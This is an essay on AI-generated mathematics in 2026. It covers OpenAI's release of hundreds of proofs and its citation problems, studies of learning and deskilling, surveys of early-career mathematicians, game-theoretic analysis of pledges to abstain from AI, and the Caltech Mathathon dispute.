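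Huiberts thinks OpenAI did poor work by these standards. It didn't attribute ideas properly, it spread 372 results over 719 files, and some of the errors were serious enough to justify a retraction. Miller (2026) had already made the same complaint about citations in OpenAI's ten summer results on 3 August, in *Does the inability to perform simple literature/web searches really reflect "superhuman intelligence"?*, even though the company had acknowledged the Leiden Declaration when it announced them.

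Missing citations deprive earlier authors of credit and make a proof harder to learn from. A reader who meets an unfamiliar technique can't tell whether the model invented it or took it from a 1970s paper that explains it properly. Without knowing which steps are routine, the reader also doesn't know where to look for the new idea.

These are mostly faults in how OpenAI prepared the papers, and they don't prove that AI models can't write clear ones. The company has promised better citations and exposition in future releases. It used an average of only about three hours of computing per result, so it could presumably have used more to improve the writing.

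### From a manuscript to an explanation

The result that attracted the most attention shows that specialists can learn a great deal from an AI-generated proof. It concerns the Riemann zeta function, which extends the sum 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + … to complex numbers s. Its zeros (the values of s where it equals zero) control how evenly the primes are spread. Apart from some well-understood exceptions, all the zeros have a real part between 0 and 1, and the Riemann hypothesis is that this real part is always exactly 1/2.

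The weaker quasi-Riemann hypothesis is that no zero has a real part greater than some fixed number θ, which is less than 1. It implies that the standard formula for estimating the number of primes up to x has an error of at most about x^θ. There are around 4 × 10^97 primes up to 10^100. If θ were 0.9, the formula would be wrong by at most about 10^90, a tiny fraction of the total. The full Riemann hypothesis lowers that bound to about 10^50, but Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University said that most consequences of the full hypothesis already follow from the weaker one.

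According to Constantin, OpenAI had a person edit this manuscript to make it more readable before the release, which it did for almost none of the others. Number theorists then began studying it, and Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reported their first conclusions on 19 October, 13 days after the manuscript came out.

Specialists had expected a proof to need new concepts, but the model proved the hypothesis by connecting ideas they already knew. It relied partly on techniques developed by Radziwiłł and Alexander Dunn of the Georgia Institute of Technology. From the proof, specialists learned that their own tools were much more powerful than they had thought, which they could not have learned just from being told that the hypothesis was true.

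On 19 October Terence Tao posted a sketch of a proof that there are no Siegel zeros, which are hypothetical zeros of functions related to the zeta function that lie extremely close to 1. The next day, in *An experimental AI-math challenge*, Tao (2026) invited people to learn more by using AI to compare the various new proofs on the subject.

His challenge uses an old problem about factorisation. Every whole number greater than 1 factors into primes in only one way. The same is true in some larger number systems built from the square root of −d. Carl Friedrich Gauss knew nine values of d for which it is true: 1, 2, 3, 7, 11, 19, 43, 67 and 163. He believed there were no others, and Kurt Heegner was the first to prove this, in 1952.

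If there were a tenth value, d, there would also be a Siegel zero roughly 1/√d away from 1. The larger d is, the closer the zero must be to 1. Proving that zeros stay a definite distance from 1 therefore limits how large a tenth value could be. In 1976 Dorian Goldfeld's method gave a limit of e^7000, and Joseph Oesterlé later reduced it to e^55, or about 8 × 10^23.

Tao wants people to extract such a limit from each of the new proofs, without using Heegner's method. If a limit is low enough, a computer can check the remaining cases, which would give a new solution to Gauss's problem. The limits would also let mathematicians compare how strong the different arguments are. Tao considers working out the limits a suitable job for AI because it would be tedious by hand, and if it works, AI will have helped people understand the AI-produced proofs.

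This is probably close to a best case, though. The quasi-Riemann hypothesis was famous, a person had edited the manuscript, and some of its first readers had invented techniques it used. Most of the other 371 families have few of these advantages. People also have little time to catch up, since an AI-assisted proof of the full Riemann hypothesis followed in November.

### Volunteers revise the papers

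On 24 October four mathematicians announced oai-math-revised, an online repository where volunteers improve OpenAI's papers by adding citations and rewriting arguments. Nellore and colleagues invited students, postdocs, professors and enthusiasts to take part, and asked for reviewers in each of OpenAI's subject categories. Tao, who published the announcement on his blog, used Anthropic's Claude for his own edits.

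Lior Silberman and others objected that volunteers were doing unpaid work for a company, which supporters of the project disputed. The objection has some merit. According to Huiberts, whoever proves a theorem has a duty to explain it, and OpenAI left much of that duty to other people. AGMAI had specifically told companies not to do this. If volunteers clean up the papers for free, OpenAI has less reason to pay for better ones, and it can cite the improved versions as evidence that its release was useful.

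But mathematicians need readable papers too, and they would go without them if everybody waited for OpenAI. The volunteers control their own repository, and a student may learn a lot by carefully rewriting a proof. The objection is therefore a better argument for making OpenAI pay than for leaving the papers as they are. The company has said it will fund workshops and conferences on understanding AI results, but that isn't the same as paying the people who revise its papers.

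An AHM member could probably contribute because the volunteers don't work with OpenAI, though some members would still see contributing as helping the company. The member would have to write the revisions personally, without Claude.

Using Claude also makes it harder to tell how much the project helps people understand mathematics. Weinreich argues that people understand best what they have written up themselves. A volunteer who works out a confusing step and then explains it learns much more than one who asks a model for a clearer version and approves it after a quick read, even if later readers find both explanations equally helpful.

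### Do people who rely on AI lose skills?

Most controlled studies of AI and learning involve school or university students. Some of the clearest evidence of harm comes from a randomised trial in Turkey, reported in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani and colleagues, 2025). The trial assigned nearly a thousand secondary-school students to practise mathematics with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, with a version designed to give hints without revealing the answer, or without AI.

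During practice, students with the ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher than those without AI, and students with the hint-giving version scored 127% higher. All of them then took an exam without AI. Those who had practised with the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had practised without AI, apparently because many had used the chatbot to get answers. Those who had received hints did about as well as those who had practised without AI. The hints prevented most of the harm, but the improvement during practice did not carry over to the exam.

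Three randomised trials of AI tutors reported in 2026 had very different results:

- In Sierra Leone, Google DeepMind tested eight weeks of teacher-led lessons with its Gemini tutor, as it reported in *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone*. Mathematics scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations, which would move an average student to about the 60th percentile. This was more than a year of typical progress, and stronger students gained most.
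- In 18 middle schools in Tennessee, Oreopoulos and Low found in *One Click Away* that students who used Khan Academy, an online learning site, with an AI tutor made small gains. Students who used the site without the tutor made similar ones. Few students used the tutor much.
- At an American university, Liu and colleagues studied the courses of 30 instructors in *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring*. Access to a tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations when they compared sections of the same course. That would move an average student down to about the 36th percentile.

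Teachers led the use of the tutor in Sierra Leone, which may help explain the better result. But the three trials also differed in the students' ages, the software, the subjects and the measure of success, so they can't show which difference mattered. Google has a commercial interest in its own tutor. The Tennessee trial involved so little use that its result is weak evidence about the effects of heavy use.

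None of these students were doing research. A study of software developers comes somewhat closer, because they were adults learning an unfamiliar tool for work they already did. For *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) randomly gave AI help to some of 52 mostly junior developers learning a new programming library. Those with AI didn't finish significantly faster, and on a quiz afterwards they averaged 50%, compared with 67% for those without it, a difference of about 0.74 standard deviations.

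Developers who asked the AI to explain concepts did better on the quiz than those who only had it write the code. This fits the Turkish result, but the developers chose how to use the AI, so those who asked for explanations may have been more curious or more able to begin with.

Experienced people may lose skills too. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find precancerous growths. When the doctors worked without AI, the share of examinations in which they found at least one growth fell from 28.4% before its introduction to 22.4% afterwards. This was a before-and-after comparison, not a trial, so other changes during that time may have contributed to the drop.

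The results probably apply best to new doctoral students, who are still learning established techniques and often start on problems that models can solve easily. A student who gets each lemma from a chatbot is like the Turkish students who asked for answers. This very likely does some harm, but how much can't be predicted from the size of the effect in Turkey.

The trial results apply less well to established researchers. A professor who has proved theorems for 30 years won't forget how after asking a model for a few references. Looking for signs of disease on a screen is also a very different skill from inventing a proof. The trials tested what people could do after hours or weeks, on questions with known answers, while research takes months or years and has no answer key. Researchers who use AI every day might gradually become worse at finding ideas, or they might get better because they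 see more ideas. No published trial seems to have followed research mathematicians, or even doctoral students in mathematics, for long enough to find out.

### Does the whole field understand less?

Henry Cohn of MIT wrote about the danger to the field in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* (2026), a week after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof. He argues that understanding can't be separated from usefulness, because people who lack crucial understanding can't work out what they need to know. If they ask mathematicians for an answer without the reasons, they may ask the wrong question and get a correct answer that doesn't help them.

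"Technical debt" is a programmers' term for shortcuts that save time now but make more work later. The comparison suits OpenAI's October release, which added hundreds of results in one day. Mathematicians will have to spend years explaining them and connecting them to the rest of the subject.

But mathematicians can understand more than before even as the debt grows. The quasi-Riemann hypothesis had no proof in September, and by late October several number theorists understood a good deal about a proof of it. If people digest 50 of the 372 families and ignore the rest, they will understand a smaller share of the theorems that have proofs, but more mathematics than they did before the release.

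AI would reduce total understanding only if it displaced work that people would otherwise have done and learned from. Tao has described two ways this could happen. In a passage that the programmer Willison (2026) quoted on 9 September, he wrote that people are now mining good open problems like a non-renewable resource, so such problems may become scarce. He also feared that mathematicians would stop sharing promising ideas, since a rumour can now prompt a company to solve a problem before the original researchers have explored it fully. If they stopped, they would learn less from each other even if the number of published proofs kept rising.

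Both fears are plausible, but new theorems also raise new questions. Tao's own challenge grew out of the October results and may give many people something worthwhile to do. It is too early to know which effect will be larger.

Researchers could measure at least part of this by taking a random sample of the October families and checking every six months whether anyone outside OpenAI had lectured on each result, written an independent explanation or used its method to prove something else. They would need a comparison group of equally prominent theorems proved by people, because mathematicians ignore many human papers too. They could also question specialists on a proof's main idea, or on what would go wrong if one assumption changed.

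Citation counts would be a poor measure of understanding, because an author can cite a theorem without understanding its proof. The number of papers revised in oai-math-revised would be only slightly better, especially if models did much of the rewriting. Nobody appears to have published a suitable study, and one done two months after the release could show only the quickest reactions. It is reasonable to worry that the field as a whole understands less, but so far there is little direct evidence for or against this.

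### What this means for the promises on text and research

The October release supports the promise not to publish AI-generated text. Many of the papers were hard to follow and cited sources poorly, and volunteers are now spending time on repairs the publisher should have made. If individual mathematicians also routinely published unedited AI output, readers would have even more to sort through.

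But the pledge is stricter than this evidence justifies. The damage comes from publishing text that nobody has checked, understood or properly connected to earlier work. The pledge also rules out AI drafts that an author has carefully checked and corrected, although readers might learn more from such a draft than from a badly written human paper. However, a complete ban is easier to follow than a rule about how much checking is enough.

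Studies of learning provide the best support for the optional promise not to use AI in research. People who let a model do the task they are trying to learn often end up worse at it, so a doctoral student has a good reason to prove the early lemmas without AI. The studies also suggest that hints and explanations do less harm than ready-made answers, and that AI tutoring sometimes helps. They provide almost no evidence about experienced mathematicians who use a model to search the literature or do a long calculation.

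The caucus promise makes no exceptions for experienced mathematicians or particular kinds of task. Caucus members could take up Tao's challenge only by calculating the limits without AI, although he chose the task partly because it is so tedious to do by hand. They may prefer to work by hand because they enjoy it or object to AI companies, but the research on learning gives them little reason to think it would help them understand the proofs better.

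## Does abstaining protect academic careers or harm them?

A doctoral student who works without AI may become a better mathematician and still lose a job to somebody with more papers. Developpez.com listed protecting academic careers among the AHM's aims, and this might well work if every mathematician refused to use AI. But most mathematicians haven't joined the refusal, so an abstainer without a permanent post has to compete with people who use AI.

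The risk depends on which promises a member has made. Ordinary AHM members may ask a model for proofs, so as long as they stay in academia they lose little more than the time it takes to write everything themselves, while members of the AI-free caucus give up much more.

### What early-career researchers said

Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff (2026), in *Early career researcher responses to AI in math*, asked graduate students and postdocs how AI had affected their work and plans. The three are doctoral students at MIT who had already surveyed their own department. They ran a longer online survey, open to everyone, from 17 September to 8 October. Colleagues at other universities forwarded it to their departments, and it spread by word of mouth and through group chats at conferences. They received 268 responses from nearly 60 institutions, about 85% from graduate students and the rest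 from postdocs. Most respondents were pure mathematicians, and most worked in the United States.

Brandenberger and colleagues warn that their survey was not a rigorous scientific study, and that their own opinions may have influenced the questions and the choice of groups they contacted. Almost everyone answered before the October release. Nobody knows how many people saw the survey, and people worried about AI may have been more likely to respond.

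The paper presents most of its results as charts. Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career* (2026) and Romero's *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will* (2026) give the main percentages.

| | Negative answer | Positive answer |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of staying in academic mathematics | 69.9% lower | About 9% higher |
| Getting a tenure-track job | 76.3% harder | 6.9% easier |
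| Motivation to do research | 77% less | 10% more |
| Using AI for research | 54.8% dislike it | 31% like it |

Selection probably can't explain all of this. Even if people whose chances of staying had fallen were twice as likely to answer as everyone else, the true share would still be about 54%.

But the 69.9% includes everyone whose chances fell at all, so a drop from 95% to 90% counts the same as a drop from 60% to 10%. Romero's subtitle, "This is what a dying field looks like", goes well beyond what that figure shows, although he accepts that people may not act on their answers. According to Radar Digital, 81% had considered changing their plans because of AI, but only 8% had decided to do so and 56% were undecided.

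Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* reported a more cheerful mood among mathematicians in Philadelphia in July. Its reporter talked to over 20 of them, from prominent professors to incoming graduate students, and many were optimistic about what AI would do for their own work in the near future. These conversations took place before the Navier–Stokes result, and the professors already had jobs.

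Many respondents use AI despite disliking it. Of the 227 who listed their uses, 85% search the literature with it, 68% look for mistakes, 54% prove particular results and 13% have generated complete proofs. Nearly half of all 268 respondents therefore use AI to prove results. The survey didn't ask about the AHM, so it can't show whether members expect worse prospects than non-members do. But a caucus member who applies for the same jobs as these respondents will mostly compete with AI users.

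The written answers vary. One person said AI had "increased my research productivity significantly". Another had published write-ups of proofs that AI had discovered, and said they were "good for my CV, but I am not proud of them". A student who avoids AI for fear of never learning to solve problems had noticed that colleagues who use it have more publications. A fourth respondent was relaxed about it, saying "I just wanted to know, and however I get to know is fine."

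Several people have become more secretive. One research group had agreed to work on a problem with little help from AI and described it to a visiting student, who then sent the group's leader an AI-generated proof. Another respondent no longer thinks it safe to list open problems at the end of a paper. Abstainers are especially likely to be beaten to a result because they take longer to finish a project. It can happen to AI users too, and 76.5% of respondents said they would be unhappy if AI solved a problem they had worked on.

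DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026), a Chinese report on the survey, added that nearly 70% of respondents feared research funding would move to private AI laboratories. More than half thought their departments were handling AI badly. Respondents with very different opinions of AI agreed most about its effects outside mathematics, the strain on reviewing and unequal access to computing power.

### More papers, and perhaps fewer jobs

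No one seems to have counted yet how many mathematics posts universities have cut or added because of AI. A count would be early, since American departments fill most posts once a year and people applying this autumn would normally start in autumn 2027. Washington University in St. Louis' *What Happens to Mathematicians When AI Can Do the Math?* suggests that tenure and conservative hiring will delay the effects, and that a fall in graduate enrolment may be five to seven years away.

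One survey respondent imagined an administrator choosing between a postdoc at $40,000 a year and $2,000 of AI computing for a professor, and had "no faith" that the administrator would choose well. Etingof and Gerovitch are more hopeful, because they expect universities to keep needing human teachers. They also point out that donors have endowed a noticeable share of posts specifically for mathematics, and universities generally can't spend that money on anything else. This is a good reason to think that mathematics departments will survive, but it is less reassuring for postdocs, since many of their posts are paid for by grants with no such restriction.

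The growth in papers is much easier to measure. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, reported that arXiv received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. Submissions grew by just under 10% a year over the first eight years and by about 40% a year over the next two. These figures cover all subjects on arXiv. AI research has grown fastest, but 闻 (2026) noted that the other categories had also roughly doubled in two years.

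The share of mathematics preprints that acknowledge using AI rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August, according to Abrishami's *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use*, written for the research group Epoch AI. Six percent credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research. Actual use is probably higher, since people have reasons not to mention it.

On 1 October arXiv began limiting everybody to two submissions a month, including rejected papers. arXiv still received 42,000 new papers that month, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). The limit was unlikely to shorten mathematicians' publication lists, because it allows 24 papers a year and one survey respondent thought more than six was already a "fever of productivity".

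Journal editors already receive more AI-written proofs than they can vet, which makes it harder to sort the good papers from the rest. The Association for Human Mathematics describes "an explosion in AI-coauthored submissions", though it gives no figures. If referees take longer or check less carefully, a hiring committee learns less from whether a journal has accepted a candidate's paper.

A long publication list used to be good evidence of ability because weaker mathematicians could rarely produce one. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that 20 out of 100 applicants are strong. Before AI, 60% of the strong applicants and 10% of the others have at least five papers. That makes 12 strong applicants and 8 others, so a committee that picks one of them at random has a 60% chance of getting a strong mathematician. With AI, 90% of the strong applicants and 60% of the others have at least five papers.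 That makes 18 strong applicants and 48 others, and the chance falls to 27%.

However, a short publication list counts more against a mathematician after AI. In the same example, 10% of the people with fewer than five papers were strong before AI, and only 6% are afterwards. An abstainer with three careful papers therefore looks weaker than before unless the committee knows why there are only three. This is the best career argument for the mark beside caucus members' names. The mark might also help the survey respondent who feared that people now assume everyone uses AI "unless demonstrated otherwise".

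But nobody checks the mark. As long as it brings no advantage, hardly anyone has a reason to claim it falsely. If committees started to favour people who have it, some AI users would be tempted to join the caucus, and committees would soon learn much less from the mark.

### Two applicants for one job

In this invented example, Mira and Jonas are equally good mathematicians applying for the same job, which is worth 10 points to each of them. The committee mostly counts papers. If both use AI, or neither does, each has a 50% chance. If only one does, that person has more papers and an 80% chance. Both dislike working with AI, and whoever uses it loses 2 points for reduced enjoyment, reduced learning and subscription fees. The table gives Mira's points first.

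| | Jonas abstains | Jonas uses AI |
|---|---|---|
| Mira abstains | 5, 5 | 2, 6 |
| Mira uses AI | 6, 2 | 3, 3 |

If Jonas abstains, Mira gets 5 points by abstaining too and 6 by using AI. If he uses AI, she gets 2 by abstaining and 3 by using it. She gains a point from AI whatever he does, and he is in the same position. So both use it and get 3 points each, when they would have had 5 each if both had abstained. Each has a 50% chance of the job either way. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

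One respondent said they would "strongly prefer to never use AI in math" but felt pressure to keep up with those who do. They would strictly follow a field-wide agreement if there were one.

Now suppose that Mira and Jonas both publicly promise to abstain, and that nobody will punish them if they don't. Mira still gains a point by secretly using a model, so she will keep her word only if she expects to lose more than a point by breaking it. If the embarrassment of being caught would lose her 4 points, the chance of being caught has to be above one in four, which is high for a private conversation with a chatbot. Guilt can deter her even if nobody finds out, and it is probably what keeps most caucus members to their promise.

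A public promise is more useful to people who are happy to abstain as long as others do. Suppose Mira would feel 2 points' worth of guilt about using AI if Jonas was abstaining, but none if he was using it too. Using AI while he abstains would then give her 4 points instead of 6, so she would rather abstain too and get 5. She will still use AI if she expects him to, but a public list of names can reassure her that he won't.

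A real job may attract hundreds of applicants, though, and most of them won't have promised to abstain. If Mira abstains because Jonas has promised to, both can lose to a third applicant who uses AI. The list would protect careers in this way only if most of the serious competitors for a job were on it. That is still far from the case, since the caucus has only several hundred members, and some of them are professors who aren't looking for a job.

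### Committees that test understanding

Suppose the committee also asks applicants to explain one of their recent proofs at the blackboard and answer questions. On this test alone, an AI user would have a 40% chance of beating an abstainer, who has worked out every step. If the test and the papers count equally, the AI user's overall chance would be 60%, the average of 40% on the test and 80% on the papers.

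| | Jonas abstains | Jonas uses AI |
|---|---|---|
| Mira abstains | 5, 5 | 4, 4 |
| Mira uses AI | 4, 4 | 3, 3 |

Mira now does better by abstaining, whatever Jonas does, so neither of them needs a promise to abstain. Using AI would raise her chance of getting the job by 10 percentage points, which is worth 1 point, but she would still lose 2 points by using it.

Mira loses 2 points by using AI, so it is worth using only if it raises her chance by more than 20 percentage points. It no longer does so once the test makes up more than a quarter of the decision.

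This result depends heavily on the assumption that AI users understand their proofs less well. If Mira had asked a model mainly for hints and explanations, she might do as well at the blackboard as Jonas, and the test would have to count for more than a third for abstaining to be the better choice. If she had learned so much from the model that she had a better than 70% chance on the test, abstaining would never be the better choice. Somebody who doesn't mind using AI loses nothing by it, so even the original test would have to count for more than three quarters to make abstaining worthwhile. The 31% of respondents who like using AI would be even harder to persuade to abstain.

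Some mathematicians already want committees to judge candidates on more than their papers and proofs. Etingof and Gerovitch propose relying more on talks, discussion, oral examination, mentoring and collaborative work, and not treating papers alone as decisive. DeepTech quoted the German mathematician Moritz Kaßmann as saying that until the end of August, the main standard for hiring and promotion was who had proved a theorem first. He wants clear explanation, community-building and new directions to count for more. In November, the German Mathematical Society called on mathematicians to create new conditions for younger researchers, who are under the most pressure from evaluation.

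In practice, a committee can't question several hundred applicants for an hour each, so it will probably keep using publication lists to decide whom to invite. An abstainer who would do very well at the blackboard may therefore never get an interview. One respondent suggested that journals should refuse any paper whose author can't submit a video lecture explaining it. Committees could watch some of these lectures before choosing whom to interview, although an author could get a model to write the script, and viewers couldn't ask questions.

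Rewarding understanding also shouldn't mean asking young mathematicians to spend their careers explaining what AI has proved. According to DeepTech, more than half of respondents would not want to stay if "proof digestion" became the main creative work. One respondent doubted that anyone would fund it on a large scale and suspected that tenured people were leading the conversation about it.

### Who can afford to abstain

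Tenured professors risk the least by abstaining. They may publish fewer papers and win fewer grants, but they keep their jobs, and their colleagues knew their work before AI could do it. Baker, an established mathematician, specified that AI is a fantastic tool for him "at this stage in my career". Young researchers whose papers a model could reproduce have no such record, and one asked "how will future hiring committees know that I'm smart".

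Professors who keep the pledge also put their students at some disadvantage, because joint papers have to comply with it. By contrast, one student respondent's supervisor expects the group to use AI heavily, which leaves less time to learn things without it.

For students and postdocs, a lot depends on timing. A first-year doctoral student won't apply for jobs for several years, probably learns the most from working unaided at this stage, and may eventually face hiring committees whose standards have changed. A postdoc whose contract ends next summer doesn't have that time. Many people may do best to avoid AI early on and reconsider later, which they can do without joining the caucus. Members can presumably leave it, but anyone who compares the public lists will notice.

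The promise not to work with AI companies carries a different risk, which falls mainly on people who fail to get an academic job, since tenured professors are unlikely to move to such a company anyway. One respondent was considering a move into AI safety, which Etingof and Gerovitch list among the promising areas of employment for mathematicians. A member could do this work at a university or a non-profit organisation but would have to leave the AHM to do it at OpenAI or Anthropic.

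Money affects the choice between using AI and abstaining. Of the 181 respondents who said how they paid for AI subscriptions, 62% paid at least partly themselves, while 23% had access through their university or department and 20% through a supervisor or research group. DeepTech reported that about 17% of all respondents paid $200 a month for the most expensive version of ChatGPT, which is $2,400 a year, or 6% of a $40,000 postdoc salary. One person feared that the job market would become a "class struggle" between those who can afford the most powerful models and those who can't.

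A mathematician's university can also affect their access to expensive models. In *Early-stage mathematicians in the age of AI*, seewoo5 (2026), a doctoral student at Berkeley, describes first using them at a symposium held there, and thinks being at Berkeley was the main reason for getting into the symposium.

A researcher at a poorer institution who can't pay for the best models gives up less by abstaining than a rival at a rich one. Such researchers would also gain the most if the whole field abstained, because their rivals would lose a bigger advantage. But a voluntary pledge doesn't make the whole field abstain, since rivals can decline to sign. In November OpenAI announced that it would extend free access to as many as 200,000 researchers. If the free models are good enough, the gap between rich and poor departments should shrink, but researchers at poorer institutions will then give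 up about as much by abstaining as everyone else.

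## Can the refusal change what AI companies and institutions do?

A mathematician who works without AI may publish fewer papers and perhaps lose a job. Some AHM members will accept that for their own reasons, but the sacrifice is easier to justify if it also changes how AI companies, journals and universities behave. Members could try to do this by withholding their labour, denying the companies publicity, persuading colleagues to do the same, or changing the rules the whole profession has to follow.

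### Withholding labour

Nobody keeps a reliable count of research mathematicians. A rough guess is 50,000 to 100,000 worldwide, which would make the AHM's thousand or so members 1–2% of them.

AI companies still rely on mathematicians. They employ some, and the AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November came from an "Anthropic mathematician", according to a New York Times headline cited in Learning Curve's *How a Student-Led AI Math Contest Became a Lightning Rod*. Other mathematicians write test problems. The non-profit Epoch AI runs a collection of unsolved problems, each with a program that can check a proposed answer. One problem is to find a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a 668-by-668 grid of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. A computer can check such a grid almost instantly, but somebody has to choose the problem and write the program.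 Epoch AI sells access to these programs to anyone, and its main cost is paying mathematicians. But it has also advertised for problems on the website of 3Blue1Brown, a popular mathematics video channel, so it can look beyond the profession.

Mathematicians also grade what the models produce. In October, First Proof (2026) tested five AI systems on ten problems that mathematicians had solved without publishing the solutions. Each system had 24 hours and no human help. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved seven of the ten for $36. ProofCouncil solved nine for $1,888. It runs on OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models, but a team of academics built it. First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) lists Johannes Schmitt, who co-wrote the Leiden Declaration, as a member of that team.

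Thirty expert reviewers graded the solutions. They judged the citations adequate in only four of Astra's ten, and a third of ProofCouncil's received negative average scores for exposition. So the companies probably need mathematicians more to judge whether other people could learn from a proof than to find one.

AI companies don't need many mathematicians. Suppose a company wants 30 referees and half the people it asks say yes, so it has to ask 60. If 2% of mathematicians now refuse on principle, it has to ask 61 or 62. A boycott this small could still hurt in a narrow field if, say, only five people can judge a proof and three of them have joined the AHM. The association would gain more from recruiting most of the experts in a few fields than from adding a thousand members spread across all fields.

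The companies also benefit from work not done directly for them. In *OpenAI Math Collection*, Fortnow (2026) catalogued 103 families of results from the October release, containing 188 papers, for specialists. The catalogue helps mathematicians, but it also makes OpenAI's output easier to use.

Members could also stop buying AI companies' products, but they would have trouble finding a substitute. The one system in First Proof's test that ran on an open-weight model cost about $2,000 in total and made major errors in every submission. Such a model may still be good enough to check a paper for mistakes, but judging by this test, it can't yet replace commercial models for proving theorems.

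### The Caltech Mathathon

Publicity depends much less on how many mathematicians take part, because a few famous ones can make an announcement more convincing. When OpenAI announced its counterexample to Erdős's unit-distance conjecture in May, it also released a paper with remarks by nine distinguished mathematicians. Silicon Reckoner's *“there's this like massive exogenous force” haunting mathematics* criticized the nine for missing a chance to address the public's concerns about AI. Institutions also lend their names. OpenAI's *Accelerating Math and Theoretical Physics with AI* (2026) advertised a day of talks that the Institute for Pure and Applied Mathematics in Los Angeles held with the company in March.

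The clearest test of withholding such support came in September, over a student competition at the California Institute of Technology. The organisers, many of them undergraduates, planned to give each of 100 teams 40 hours and $20,000 of AI credits to work on open problems. They promised on the event's website, Caltech Mathathon (2026), that teams would defend their results before leading mathematicians. They would award some prizes later, "after the math community has had time to verify these results".

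On 9 September, current and former Caltech mathematicians published an *Open Letter about the Mathathon* (2026). Tasmin Chu signed first, and eight of the first ten signatories were Caltech doctoral students. The list reached 771 names, including Peter Scholze. The signatories called on the organisers to suspend the event, since some had already suggested ways to restructure it and found the responses "inadequate and unacceptable".

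The signatories' best argument was that undergraduates might not be able to verify what the models gave them, so other mathematicians would have to do it without pay or credit. The organisers had more or less conceded this by making the later prizes depend on the community's verdict. The signatories also argued that 40 hours is too short to understand, solve and explain a problem, and that the event would give companies more influence over mathematics and mislead people about what mathematicians do. They called the idea that AI can solve conjectures faster than people "empirically dubious", but that objection looked much weaker after the October release.

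The signatories' last concern was that an event so closely tied to Anthropic and OpenAI could harm the participants' reputations. They may well have been right, but the harm would have come from colleagues who agreed with the signatories. A student deciding whether to take part could easily have heard the warning as a threat.

The organisers replied on 10 September. According to 凤凰网's retelling of a Business Insider report, they said they hadn't meant to cause such a stir and wanted to keep young people enthusiastic about mathematics at a confusing time. OpenAI withdrew its sponsorship the same day. Dan Roberts, a research lead at the company, acknowledged that AI's progress in mathematics was disruptive and said OpenAI wanted to talk more with mathematicians. McKay (2026), in *OpenAI Is Beefing With Mathematicians, Will No Longer Sponsor Caltech ‘Mathathon’*, pointed out that the mathematicians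 had used the word "destructive".

The signatories got rid of one sponsor, OpenAI, which hadn't been one for long. At the start of September, the website listed ten supporters, including Anthropic, the AI company Cognition and a mathematics programme run by DARPA, the American military's research agency, but not OpenAI. None of the ten appears to have announced that it was leaving. The signatories apparently didn't persuade the organisers to give up the idea of the event either. By late November, Learning Curve was linking to a "Caltech x SAIR Mathathon", which had a page on the SAIR foundation's competition website.

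The AHM can't take credit for this, because it hadn't yet announced itself. The letter also came out the day after OpenAI's Navier–Stokes announcement, when mathematicians were already upset with the company and it had good reason to avoid another argument. Still, OpenAI withdrew within about a day of the letter, so public criticism probably had some effect.

### What OpenAI did next

Less than four weeks later, OpenAI published its 700 files. It had given up a student event but continued the research that mathematicians were objecting to. This makes sense if the company sponsors events mainly for goodwill, since a competition that hundreds of mathematicians condemn brings very little. A proof of a famous conjecture is good publicity even if mathematicians dislike how the company behaves. Formal verification also reduces the company's need for endorsements from famous professors.

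On 16 October, Euronews' *After AI maths backlash, OpenAI pledges $5m to math foundation* (2026) reported another response, a $5m pledge from OpenAI that was presumably the money for the Simons Foundation programme. The computing for the Navier–Stokes proof alone had cost a similar amount, so the pledge was a fairly cheap way to improve relations with mathematicians, and it gave them a new reason to cooperate. Critics had now obtained an advisory group, a withdrawn sponsorship and some research funding, but OpenAI hadn't agreed to do less mathematics.

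### Persuading colleagues

A public pledge can change what mathematicians consider normal, even if they never sign it. If a few members of a department have promised not to work with AI companies, a colleague who takes a consulting job with one may have to explain why. This could eventually reduce the supply of willing experts by much more than 1–2%.

There is little sign yet that the refusal has changed what AI companies and institutions do. The share of mathematics preprints acknowledging AI had reached 25% in August, before the AHM existed, and no later figure seems to be available. A fall in that share would also be hard to interpret, because authors might still be using AI but no longer mentioning it.

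Some mathematicians object to the pressure itself. Sinclair (2026), in *Free Inquiry in Mathematics*, defends people who think about a question for ten minutes, try a ridiculous example or ask a machine what happens. Sinclair thinks they need no permission from a company or from "a mandarin class of caretakers", and that professional mathematicians may guide others but don't own the subject. This objection is stronger against the Mathathon letter than against the pledge, because the letter's signatories wanted to stop an event that others had chosen to attend. They could reply that students can still ask a chatbot anything without Caltech's name or a company's sponsorship.

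### How many people kept the Elsevier pledge

Mathematicians have led a boycott of this kind before. In January 2012, Timothy Gowers published a blog post criticising the journal publisher Elsevier for charging high prices, selling journals in large bundles and trying to restrict access to research. The post led to a public pledge called the Cost of Knowledge. Academics in any field could promise not to publish in Elsevier's journals, not to referee for them, or not to do editorial work for them.

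The boycott passed 10,000 signatures on 23 April 2012, according to *The “Cost of Knowledge” boycott trajectory* (2012), which links two earlier surges to coverage in the Guardian and on the technology site Slashdot. doc.surf's *The Cost of Knowledge* gives a total of 20,908 in August 2025, so nearly half of the signatures from the first 13 years arrived in the first three months.

Elsevier made an early concession by withdrawing its support for the Research Works Act, an American bill that would have restricted open access to research. Its parent company's share price also fell, but Aaronson's *The battle against Elsevier gains momentum* mentioned an investment firm that saw the drop as a buying opportunity because it expected the price to recover.

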